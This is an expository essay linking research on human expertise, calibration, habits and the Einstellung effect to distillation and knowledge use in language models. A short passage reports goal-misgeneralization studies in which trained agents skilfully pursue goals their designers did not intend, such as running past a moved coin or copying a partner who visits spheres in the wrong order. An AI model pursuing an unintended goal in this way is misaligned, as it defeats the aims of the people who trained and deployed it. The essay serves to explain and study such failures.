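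Kahneman and Klein see human inconsistency as the only plausible explanation for why a formula modelled on a clinician's judgements can outperform her. She may judge the same test scores differently on Monday and Friday, while the formula applies her usual weighting every time. If her departures from that weighting had mostly reflected insight into particular patients, removing them would have made the formula's judgements worse than hers. In distillation terms, the formula is a student that outperformed its teacher by averaging out noise, as some of Yu and colleagues' students may have done. It would still reproduce any mistake in her usual weighting.

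### What Kahneman and Klein agreed on

Daniel Kahneman's doubts about expert intuition began in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he got to know the candidates and could tell how well they would do. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling didn't go away. He later named it the "illusion of validity".

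Kahneman and Klein spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed. They had been studying different professions by different standards. Klein counted officers as experts if their colleagues did, while researchers in Meehl's tradition compared professionals with the best available formula. An experienced clinician can easily do better than a beginner but worse than a formula.

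Kahneman and Klein's "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009) concludes that an intuition deserves trust if the environment contains valid cues and the person has had a good opportunity to learn them. A burning building usually gives some sign that it is about to collapse, and an officer who has seen hundreds of fires has had the chance to learn those signs. There is probably no public information that reliably shows which shares will rise, since the price would already reflect it. Twenty years of trading therefore won't teach anyone to recognise those shares.

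Valid cues needn't make the outcome certain. A good poker player loses many hands, but she can learn which bets are favourable. Learning such cues requires long practice and quick feedback that is hard to misread. Psychotherapists, for example, soon find out whether a remark has upset a patient, but may never find out how the patient is doing ten years later.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Robin Hogarth, another psychologist, contrasts "kind" learning environments, where feedback is accurate, with "wicked" ones, where it misleads. He cites an early twentieth-century physician who accurately predicted which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. The physician checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was infecting the patients.

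In 1992, James Shanteau listed professions in which experience does and doesn't seem to produce expertise. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and insurance analysts did well. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and personnel selectors did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and not at others. An auditor may be excellent at checking unpaid invoices and poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is typical.

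Larrick and Feiler's review, *Expertise in Decision Making*, describes a consensus that expertise develops only under conditions that researchers can specify. Specifying those conditions in advance is harder. When Philip Tetlock began his long study of political forecasts, nobody knew that experts would do no better than ordinary newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein concluded only afterwards that such political events are unpredictable. This reasoning risks being circular if the main evidence that an environment lacks valid cues is that experts fail in it.

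The two conditions don't guarantee skill either. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn which young players would succeed, and useful statistics existed, but they still gave too much weight to whether a player looked like an athlete.

### Why feeling sure is a poor guide

A correct intuition and a mistaken one feel much the same. People's confidence depends largely on how well the information fits together, so several flimsy reports that repeat each other can make someone very sure. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Between 50% and 90% of students got this wrong, depending on the university, although checking takes a few seconds.

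Fractionated expertise, which means being skilled at some tasks in a field but not others, makes confidence an even less reliable sign of skill. A financial analyst who has often been right about which companies will sell more of their products may feel just as sure about which shares are underpriced, even though she has had useful feedback on sales but very little on share prices.

Klein found that weather forecasters and structural engineers typically refuse to give opinions outside their speciality, perhaps because they get clear feedback and suffer directly from their mistakes. Greve (2018), in *Skill and Scepticism*, calls the ability to detect misleading intuitions "sceptical skill". He gives the example of an optical illusion in which parallel lines seem to slant. Someone who suspects a trick still sees them slant, but she compares each line with the next and correctly judges that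 they are parallel.

### A student learns what its teacher will say

In answer-only distillation, the student's training environment consists of questions and the teacher's verdicts. This environment meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions very well. If the teacher is consistent, the question contains nearly everything needed to predict its verdict, and the student gets exact feedback on a huge number of examples. The student therefore has the opportunity to learn what the teacher will say, but whether it also learns about the world depends on how accurate the teacher's verdicts are.

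Suppose a teacher is right on 70% of questions and its student gives the same answer on 98% of them. The student's accuracy must be between 68% and 72%. A developer who measured only agreement would mistake the student for an expert. Like the physician who examined his patients' tongues, she would be using a check that isn't independent of what it is supposed to check.

Some tasks have an easy independent check, such as running a program to see whether it works. Ruoss and colleagues trained their chess student only on Stockfish's evaluations, but they could also test it in games, where it lost points because of its weaknesses. If Stockfish had consistently misjudged some kind of position, a student that copied the mistake would also tend to lose from such positions.

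Other answers can only be judged, because no game or calculation can check them. Suppose a teacher model grades essays and slightly prefers long ones. Its student will learn this preference too. The developers could compare the student's grades with human ones, as Yu and colleagues did with their student's verdicts, but people may also be impressed by length. Long-term advice falls in between, because people may eventually learn that it was bad, but usually too late to help with training.

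Shanteau's findings on auditors suggest that it is unsafe to assume a model is about as reliable on other questions as it is on those with known answers. A student model that learned arithmetic and essay grading from the same teacher could be excellent at arithmetic but biased when grading essays, and it would do both just as quickly.

### How well models know when they are right

A model's confidence would help if it dropped when the model was likely to be wrong. Researchers call a model calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are correct, and similarly for every other level. To measure how far a model falls short, they sort its answers into groups B_1 to B_M by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error,

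ECE = Σ_m (|B_m|/N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|,

where N is the total number of answers, acc is the share of a group that is correct and conf is the group's average confidence. If a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 48 right, and gives 40 with 65% confidence and gets 26 right, the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09. A low error isn't enough to make confidence useful. A model that is right 70% of the time and always claims 70% confidence has no error at all, but gives no hint about which answers to check.

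One way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times, group the answers by meaning (so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one), and take the share of the most common answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered at once in a word or a sentence, but not reliably calibrated when they used chain of thought. Models further trained to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated in either case.

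The proposed explanation is that correcting miscalibration is an easy way for a base model to improve its predictions. If the model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time, giving that answer less often would make it better at predicting its training text. Training should make this correction if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer. With chain of thought it often can't, because the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't done yet. Nakkiran and colleagues have proved only parts of this account, but their experiments fit its predictions.

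A student distilled on its teacher's spread of answers learns to give a wrong answer with 90% confidence if the teacher gives that answer nine times in ten. The student's confidence matches how often the teacher gives an answer rather than how likely the answer is to be correct. Filtering the training data by agreement among the teacher's answers could make the student even more overconfident, because it removes the questions on which the teacher's answers varied.

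Reasoning seems to help models state their confidence accurately in words. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six models trained to reason at length with their ordinary versions. Each model answered questions and then chose one of ten levels of confidence, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. One of them, R1-Distill-Qwen, had learned by trace distillation to write out its reasoning as DeepSeek-R1 does.

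| Model | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: calibration error | NonambigQA: accuracy | NonambigQA: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 51.7% | 0.297 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 72.7% | 0.042 | 49.1% | 0.195 |

Both tests consist of factual questions, and the distilled model answered about as many correctly as the ordinary one. Its confidence was a much better guide to whether its answers were correct, although an error of 0.195 is still large. The ordinary model gave a confidence of about 85% or 95% on more than four-fifths of the TriviaQA questions.

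The improvement seems to come from the reasoning itself. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they wrote, and worsened when Yoon and colleagues removed passages in which a model considered alternatives or backtracked. Ordinary models also improved when the prompt included examples of this kind of reasoning. Unlike a model that answers immediately, one that has first written "but it could have been Pericles" can use that written doubt when it states its confidence.

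This doesn't contradict the finding that chain of thought disrupts calibration, because how often a model repeats an answer is a different measure from the confidence it states. The ordinary models in the second study had also been instruction-trained and were overconfident to begin with. Neither experiment shows what answer-only distillation does to calibration. The ordinary models still wrote a little reasoning before they answered, so the study compared short reasoning with long reasoning.

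The benefit may also be smaller than it appears from these numbers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between instruction-tuned and reasoning models on short factual questions, including those in TriviaQA. The paper suggests this is because such questions need little reasoning.

Some training methods make calibration worse. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes this as a known effect of reinforcement learning that rewards a model only for correct answers, since a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. The paper proposes having the model attempt each question several times and adding a reward for agreement among correct attempts and disagreement among wrong ones. A model trained this way should give varied answers to questions it can't answer, which makes the gaps in its knowledge visible.

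Developers rarely publish the figures that would show whether such methods are needed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found no calibration results in public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They argue that developers could easily add calibration results because most benchmarks in those reports already provide a way to check whether an answer is correct. They also warn that a generator's confident errors can pass into the next round of training data.

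Researchers haven't yet agreed on how to define a model's confidence or a correct answer when answers are open-ended. They could use another model to grade the answers, but the calibration score would then depend on that model's grades. If the grader were also the student's teacher, a student that had learned the teacher's biases could appear perfectly calibrated.

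## Do automatic responses follow when the goal changes?

A driver who takes the same road to work every weekday may take it by mistake on a Saturday when she meant to go to the shops, driving as fast and accurately as ever. Psychologists who study learning reserve the word "habit" for a response that persists when its outcome is no longer wanted. A fast response need not be a habit in this sense. A practised typist hardly thinks about her fingers, but she types a different word as soon as she wants to.

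### Making a reward unwanted

The standard test for habits comes from Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson's experiments with rats in the early 1980s. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. Hungry rats first learn to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then make the pellets unwanted, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by making them feel sick after eating some. Finally, the rats return to the lever, which no longer delivers pellets.

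The test has to leave out the pellets, because a rat that still received them could learn from each unpleasant mouthful to stop pressing. Without them, a rat must connect the lever with pellets and take into account that it no longer wants them before it has a reason to press less than a rat that still likes them.

Moderately trained rats pressed the lever less once they no longer wanted the food, but extensively trained rats kept pressing. In a 1982 experiment by Adams, rats trained with 100 rewarded presses cut back, while those trained with 500 did not.

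Long training doesn't always stop animals from adjusting when the goal changes. Rats that learned two actions for two different foods still adjusted after extensive training. The type of reward schedule also matters. On an interval schedule, a lever press earns food only after some time has passed, while on a ratio schedule, food depends on the number of presses. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* that rats on ratio schedules stayed sensitive to the outcome, and if anything became more so with training.

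### The same test with people

*A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O’Doherty, 2009) adapted the test for people. Participants pressed one key for M&Ms and another for corn chips, with a different abstract picture showing which snack was available. One group had two eight-minute sessions on one day, while the other had twelve over three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant, and went back to the keys for three minutes without rewards.

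The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, while the three-day group kept pressing for both snacks. Activity in part of the putamen, a region deep in the brain, also increased with training. This resembled the rat result, but the analysis included only 31 people.

De Wit and colleagues tried five times to show that longer training produces habits in people. Two of the attempts were close copies of Tricomi and colleagues' experiment.

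| People | What they did | How the outcome lost its value | Shortest and longest training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Pressed pedals to avoid shocks | Researchers disconnected the electrodes on one wrist | 2 and 33 trials per signal |
| 72 | Pressed pedals to avoid loud noises | Researchers removed one earpiece | 4 and 96 trials per signal |
| 43 | Pressed keys to win coins | Some coins now cost points | 32 and 160 trials per signal |
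| 64 | Pressed keys for snacks | People ate one snack until they wanted no more | 2 and 12 sessions |
| 51 | Pressed keys for snacks | People ate one snack until they wanted no more | 1 and 6 sessions |

None of the five experiments showed the expected effect. In the shock experiment, people cut their responses to the harmless signal by 74% and to the other signal by 2%, with no reliable difference between the groups. In the larger snack experiment, the three-day group had pressed a key about 8,600 times on average and the one-day group about 1,900 times, but both groups favoured the snack they still wanted. The results were about four times as likely if training made no difference as if it did.

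These failures also affect how researchers interpret the test. A person who keeps responding for a reward she doesn't want may have a strong habit, or she may be bad at using her knowledge of the outcome. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often do poorly on such tests, and researchers had suggested that they form habits too readily. If practice barely changes the results, poor goal-directed control is a better explanation. *The evaluation of devaluation* adds another possibility, that the procedure sometimes fails to make the reward unwanted, so a person may keep pressing because she still wants a few more M&Ms.

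A later experiment did produce the effect. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a phone game and found that longer training made players less sensitive to a drop in the outcome's value. But the more engaged players, who got more practice and more rewards, were more likely to keep adjusting to the outcome. So repetition can produce habits in people, but the number of repetitions alone is a poor predictor of whether it will.

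### Habits that appear only under time pressure

Hardwick and three colleagues (2019) suspected that people form habits but usually override them before responding. They taught 22 people to press one of four keys for each of four unfamiliar symbols. After 4,000 practice trials over four days, they swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. With no time limit, people needed about 44 trials to learn the new arrangement, compared with about 40 when they had hardly practised the old one, so by this measure practice had created no habit.

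The researchers then controlled how long people had to prepare. Participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol appeared 0 to 1,200 milliseconds before that tone. With less than about 300 milliseconds, people could only guess. Between 300 and 600 milliseconds, those who had practised for four days often pressed the old key. With more time, they mostly pressed the new one. People with minimal practice showed no such rise in presses of the old key.

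Hardwick and colleagues explain this with a simple model. The old response becomes ready at time T_A and the new one, usually later, at T_B. Whichever is ready when the person moves is the one she makes, and the new response replaces the old. If the two times are independent, and we ignore guesses and lapses, the chance of making the old response at time t is

P(old response) = P(T_A ≤ t) × P(T_B > t).

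Suppose that at 450 milliseconds the old response is ready on 80% of trials and the new one on 30%. The person then makes the old response on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of trials. If more practice makes the old response ready 95% of the time, the figure rises to about 67%, even though the new response is no harder to prepare.

A second group of 14 people practised for 20 days, or 20,000 trials. In the first 300 milliseconds after accurate responses became possible, they made the old response about ten percentage points more often than the four-day group. They were not reliably slower than the four-day group to respond correctly to the swapped symbols. The extra practice seems to have made the old response faster rather than harder to override.

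This may explain why de Wit and colleagues found so little. Even in their coin task, which was designed to put people under pressure, each symbol stayed on the screen for a second. But the tests also differ in what people have to do, which is to hold back a response when a reward loses its value and to choose another response when the keys change places. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* compared the two kinds of test directly and concluded that they seem to measure distinct aspects of habit. Hardwick's experiment is therefore strong evidence that practised responses survive a change of rule, as they did for Shiffrin and Schneider's letter searchers, but weaker evidence that people keep working for rewards they don't want.

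### Stored values and recomputed ones

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains the rat results by supposing that the brain has two ways to estimate what an action is worth. A planner stores what each action leads to and what each result is worth, and combines these when choosing. A caching system stores the total future reward to expect from each action in each situation as a single number. This makes choosing quick, but the number doesn't show what the reward is.

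Suppose a rat can either rest, which is worth 4, or press a lever that sends a pellet to a tray. Going to the tray and eating the pellet is worth 10. After long training, the cached values are 4 for resting and 10 each for pressing and going to the tray. The planner has stored that pressing produces a pellet and that a pellet is worth 10. Both systems therefore favour pressing over resting.

The rat then eats pellets in its home cage and becomes ill, so a pellet is now worth 0. The planner looks two steps ahead, finds that pressing leads to a pellet worth 0, and chooses to rest. The cached value of pressing is still 10, so the caching system presses.

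To change a cached value, the rat has to experience the actions again. A common learning rule moves each value part of the way towards what follows the action. If it moves halfway each time,

Q_new = Q_old + ½(target − Q_old).

For going to the tray, the target is the reward received. For pressing, it is the current cached value of going to the tray. If the lever starts delivering pellets again, the values change as follows:

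| Unwanted pellets eaten | Cached value of pressing | Cached value of going to the tray |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 0.6 |

The first unwanted pellet doesn't change the cached value of pressing, because it lowers only the value of the second step. The caching system needs four unwanted pellets before it values resting above pressing, while the planner needed none. In the actual test, pressing earns no pellets, so its cached value falls. But it falls just as fast in a rat that still likes pellets, which is why researchers compare rats that still like pellets with rats that don't.

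Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses whichever estimate is more certain. The planner makes better use of limited experience, so it should control behaviour early in training. But each step of planning adds some error, so with enough practice the cached value becomes more reliable than planning for actions several steps from the reward. With two actions and two foods, the same amount of experience has to cover more situations, so the cached values stay uncertain for longer, which would explain why those rats kept adjusting their behaviour.

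The account fits the rat experiments well, though Daw and colleagues built it with those results in mind. In people, the match between caching and habit is less clear. An exploratory analysis of the phone game linked caching-style learning with goal-directed behaviour instead of habits.

### When a familiar method hides a better one

Expertise can also make thinking rigid, even with plenty of time. In Abraham Luchins's best-known experiments, published in 1942, people had to measure out an amount of water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, for example, they can get 100 by filling the second jar and removing the contents of the first jar once and the third jar twice:

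127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100.

After practising one method on several problems, participants got jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and had to measure 20. The practised method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but so does 23 − 3. Most of the people who had practised used the long method, while people who hadn't usually saw the short one. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the long method fails and 28 − 3 works. Many of the people who had practised couldn't solve this problem.

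Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for "attitude" or "setting". People keep approaching the problems in the same way, but this isn't a habit in Adams and Dickinson's sense, because they still want the right amount of water. The effect also appears after a handful of problems, far too few to make the arithmetic automatic.

In 2008, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet looked for the effect in strong chess players. They asked players to find the shortest win in positions that had both a well-known winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. Many players found the familiar win and missed the shorter one. They could find the shorter win in a similar position where the familiar one didn't work. The familiar idea lowered experts' performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker. If a standard deviation is 200 Elo points, as is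 usual in chess, the gap is 600, and the stronger player would expect to score about 97% of the points in a match.

The strongest players were the least affected, so more expert players aren't simply more rigid. A second study tracked players' eyes after they had found the familiar solution. The players said they were looking for a better one, but they kept looking at the squares involved in the first. Extra time is of limited use if a person spends it on the same part of the problem.

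### A student trained for one aim

Suppose a company uses a slow model to plan delivery routes that minimise driving time, then distils those routes into a student model that produces them immediately. If the company later wants to minimise fuel use instead, the slow model can plan again with the new instruction, but the student may keep giving the fastest routes.

Write T(x, g) for the teacher's answer to question x when its goal is g. If every training example had the same goal, g_0, then two different students would fit the examples perfectly:

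f_1(x, g) = T(x, g)

f_2(x, g) = T(x, g_0).

Only the first solution follows a new instruction. The training answers don't favour either one, so the result depends on what the student had already learned and which solution training happens to find. Including the goal in the prompt isn't enough to teach the student to follow it if the goal never varies, as with the face-card values in Chu and colleagues' card game.

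Whether a student can be reused for a new goal also depends on what it learned. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network scores every move, so if the goal changed to losing, a program could use the same network and pick the lowest-scoring move. A student that had learned only Stockfish's best move couldn't be reused this way.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In 2022, researchers described a related problem called goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system remains capable in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent often avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the far right.

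This differs from the rat experiments in two ways. The intended goal was always to reach the coin, so it never changed. The agent was also more flexible than a rat with a fixed response, because it could find its way through levels it had never seen. The skill it learned served two possible goals equally well in training, and it became clear which one its behaviour served only when the coin was moved.

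Shah and colleagues gave an example the same year that is even closer to distillation. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert that did so. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner too, even though it lost points. Copying had worked so reliably that training put little pressure on the agent to learn what made the expert's route correct.

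A student that learns only from its teacher's answers could have the same weakness. The remedy is to include training cases where the possible goals require different actions, such as levels with the coin in various places. But designers have to think of the alternative goals first, and a complicated task may have many.

### Reasoning that returns to the familiar problem

Writing out the reasoning doesn't always prevent rigidity. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered mathematics problems and well-known puzzles so that the usual solution no longer applied. Reasoning models often ignored the altered condition and solved the familiar version. Sometimes a model noticed the condition but decided it must be a mistake in the question.

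For example, the puzzle about a farmer who has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river can be changed so that the boat is large enough for all of them. One trip is then enough, but a model that has seen hundreds of versions with a small boat may still describe the usual seven crossings.

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, measured a similar effect. They made two sets of small changes to 279 difficult mathematics problems. The original method still worked after the first set of changes but failed after the second. On the second set, OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower than on the original problems, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored about 13 points lower. Some of this drop probably occurred because the changed problems were harder, not because the models were rigid. But the researchers also found models applying a familiar method without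 checking whether it still worked. These two models are well behind today's, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current systems.

These failures are more like those of the chess players than the key-pressing errors in Hardwick's study, because the models could generate reasoning before answering. A chain of thought helps only if it accounts for the changed condition. Trace distillation may therefore pass on a familiar line of reasoning as readily as answer-only distillation passes on a familiar answer.

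### Goals as part of the input

A network can avoid the caching system's problem if it receives the goal along with the situation. It can then learn a value Q(s, a, g) for action a in situation s under goal g, rather than a single Q(s, a) for all goals. Schaul and colleagues proposed networks of this kind in 2015. In the lever example, the network could store a value of 10 for pressing when pellets are wanted and 0 when they aren't. Changing the goal would then change its choice at once, without planning or relearning.

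A network can hold fast responses for many goals in one set of weights, provided that training covers enough goals for it to learn how the answer depends on the goal. If the goal is unfamiliar, the network may still give an answer it learned for another one. People find it harder to learn fast responses for many goals, as Shiffrin and Schneider's varied trials showed.

Researchers could test a distilled model much as Adams and Dickinson tested rats. They would train a student while the teacher pursued one aim, then state a new aim in the prompt without further training. To identify a habit, they would then check whether the student's wrong answers matched the ones the teacher gave under the old aim, because a wrong answer alone might only mean that the student can't do the new task. They could also have the student answer both immediately and after written reasoning. If Hardwick's model of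 human habits carries over, the old answers should appear mostly when the student has to respond at once.

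## Can a model put newly derived knowledge to use once it is in the weights?

A model has absorbed a procedure, such as multiplication or counting, if it can carry it out on new inputs. To absorb a conclusion, such as a new theorem, a corrected belief or the main finding of a report, the model must be able to use it to answer other questions, not just repeat it. A driver who hears that a bridge has closed, for example, can take another road, warn a colleague and guess that her parcel will arrive late, although she has practised none of these responses.

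Iterated amplification requires models to absorb both. If reasoning in one round shows that a type of server is unsafe, the assistant in the next round should stop recommending it, even to someone who hasn't asked about safety.

### Learning with no new observations

People often reach new conclusions without new information from outside. Lombrozo (2024) calls this "learning by thinking" in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*. Someone may know that today is Wednesday and that she can't park in a particular campus lot on Wednesdays, yet not realise that she can't park there today. Once she puts the two facts together, she can drive to another lot and allow ten minutes to walk back to her car.

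People also learn by explaining something to themselves, imagining how it would work, or comparing it with something else. Students prompted to explain what they were studying learned more than control groups did and gained most on problems that went beyond the material. Lombrozo gives a similar example in which GPT-4 first answered that 420 is not 60% of 700, then calculated 0.60 × 700 and corrected its answer.

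Lombrozo argues that deriving a conclusion can count as learning, even though it already followed from what the person or model knew, because knowledge can be present in a form that is hard to use. For example, it is easier to see that 47 is odd than that XLVII is, though both numerals mean the same thing.

The knowledge may even start out as a habit. Lombrozo describes a child who checks inside her shoes before putting them on, perhaps only because her parents do. When someone asks why, she says she is looking for spiders. If that is the real reason for the custom, she has derived a fact from a habit, which is the reverse of Anderson's knowledge compilation. She might then check her sleeping bag too. But people's explanations of their own behaviour are often wrong.

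People can't work out everything that follows from what they know, because the possible conclusions are endless, mistakes would spread from one to the next, and they can't tell which ones they will need. Lombrozo therefore expects people and AI systems to do much of their thinking on demand. Still, a result that took a long time to reach is worth keeping. A mathematician who had to re-prove every theorem before using it would never get to the difficult ones, and a language model is in a similar position if its reasoning disappears at the end of each conversation.

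### Context distillation

Context distillation trains a model to keep behaving as it does with a text in its prompt after the text is removed. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, compare this to typing a friend's phone number until it becomes a habit, much like Anderson's example of dialling Mary.

Suppose a company has a memo about its new refund rules. Developers start with two identical copies of a model, a teacher and a student. They give the teacher the memo and a question, such as whether a customer can return a lamp after 40 days, and the teacher reasons and answers. They then train the student to give the same answer to that question without seeing the memo or the teacher's reasoning. They repeat this with many other questions.

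Write c for the memo, x for a question, y for the teacher's full reply and f(y) for the final answer in it. The teacher's weights θ_0 stay fixed, and the student's weights θ change to minimise

−E_x E_{y∼P_θ0(· | c, x)} [ log P_θ(f(y) | x) ].

Snell and colleagues found that training on single sampled answers gave noisy results, so they had the student match the teacher's probabilities for each token instead. They tested the method on several kinds of context, using models that are now very old.

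| What the teacher had in addition | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples for ten tasks (word-overlap score) | 9.0 | 34.7 | 43.4 |
| Eight examples of turning questions into database queries | 0.3% | 27.9% | 28.2% |
| Written working for addition with up to eight digits | 0% | 95% | 93% |

Training directly on the eight database examples gave only 18.9%. Context distillation probably did better partly because the teacher could use the eight examples to answer many new questions, and the student learned from all those answers.

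Snell and colleagues ran another experiment, which resembles correcting a belief. They trained a student model to perform one of four tasks when given that task's number, then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. In one version, each number always came with the same kind of text. The student then scored 68% when given a task's correct number, but also 61% when given a wrong one, so it was mostly relying on the text. When the training mixed the kinds of text, the student scored 70% with the correct number and 16% with a wrong one. A model may therefore seem to have learned a correction when it is relying on some other clue.

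The formula covers only the questions the developers choose. A student could answer every direct question about refunds correctly and still give bad advice to someone who wants to buy a lamp now for a birthday two months away. Researchers have tested whether models can make this kind of connection by teaching them invented facts and asking questions that use the facts in a different way.

### Facts that work in one direction

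In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on facts about imaginary celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. Thirty facts always began with the name and 30 always began with the description, and the models saw each fact in 30 wordings. Other facts appeared in both orders, to give the models a chance to learn that order doesn't matter.

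After training that gave the description before the name, the largest version of GPT-3 produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. After training that gave the name first, it produced the right description from the name 50.0% of the time but never the right name from the description, and the correct name was no more likely than a random one. Changing the model's size or adding more examples didn't help.

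The same thing happened with instructions. When Llama models were trained on instructions that put the answer before the question, such as "Answer with *Charlotte's Web* when you see this question", they gave the right answer less than 7% of the time, compared with over 80% when the question came first.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and it may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals.

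The models can easily reverse a statement that is in the prompt. In ACT-R's terms, a statement in the prompt works like a declarative fact, but in the weights it works more like a one-way production rule. Anderson's geometry students started with the declarative fact, whereas these models seem to have learned something like the rule directly.

### Two facts that a model can't combine

Suppose Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. A model that knows both facts should be able to say where Russ's spouse was born. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 such pairs of facts and taught them to four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 pairs, the training also included the combined question, answered both with and without written steps, to train the models to combine facts. They tested the models on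 the other 243 pairs.

The models knew the individual facts and could usually combine them if they wrote "Hay" before answering. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure how likely an answer was, the correct city was about as likely as a city from another question.

One possible reason is that the network stored the facts in the wrong order. To answer in a single pass, it has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer and Hay's birthplace in a later one. Order was unlikely to be the whole problem, since about half the pairs should have been in the right order by chance. Balesni and colleagues tried to fix the order by training only Llama's early layers on the marriages and only later ones on the birthplaces, but this didn't help. Training the network to represent "Hay" internally partway through the question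 didn't help either.

The researchers suspect that the network represents "Hay" differently when it is about to write the name than when it has just read it. The first fact teaches the network to produce the name, while the second teaches it what to do after reading it. Writing the name down would let the network read it and then use the second fact. This would explain the results, but the experiments don't test it directly.

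Llama did better when the two facts were always in the same training document. That result is ambiguous, because the network could then learn to link Russ to Showing without using Hay. Llama also did better when both facts were in the prompt, among ten other pairs.

The clearest success came from combining a new fact with an old one. For example, the researchers taught Llama that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Llama could have learned that Martin Odersky created Scala only from its original training. It recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, so it would have answered about 65% of the combined questions correctly if it had combined the facts reliably. It got about 20% right without writing anything first. It must have combined the facts to do so, since nobody had written about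 these fictional people and Odersky together.

### Inferring a fact that no document states

A model can also learn a fact that is never stated in its training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from these places, so the model couldn't identify a place from a close neighbour. Training included about 5,000 examples for each of five places.

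When asked, the model named the correct city, such as Paris, 56% of the time. It also chose the right local food 57% of the time from options that included food from neighbouring countries. No training example mentioned food, and the model didn't write out any reasoning.

In another task, models saw individual coin flips and had to learn how biased each coin was. Telling a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so no single example could reveal the answer. The models often failed to state the bias correctly, but the probabilities they gave to "0.7" and "0.8" showed which coin a model had learned about for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4.

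The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs of simple functions with meaningless names. The model could often write out a function's definition, such as x + 14, and could work backwards from an output to an input, although it was trained only in the forward direction. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this avoids the reversal problem because the model can already invert x + 14 and only has to learn which function the name refers to. By contrast, nothing in its earlier training connects Daphne Barrington with a film.

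In several of these experiments, models seem to succeed when they can connect a new fact to something they learned earlier. Once a model has connected City 50337 with Paris, it can use what it already learned about Paris, just as Llama could with Scala. This doesn't explain why two new facts are so hard to combine, a question Balesni and colleagues leave open. But it suggests that a model may find it easier to use a discovery in a familiar subject than one that introduces several new ideas at once.

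### The same material in the prompt and in the weights

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares how Gemini 1.5 Flash answers the same questions after training on a set of documents and with those documents in its prompt. On Berglund and colleagues' celebrity dataset, the model scored near zero on reversed questions after ordinary training and almost perfectly with the documents in its prompt.

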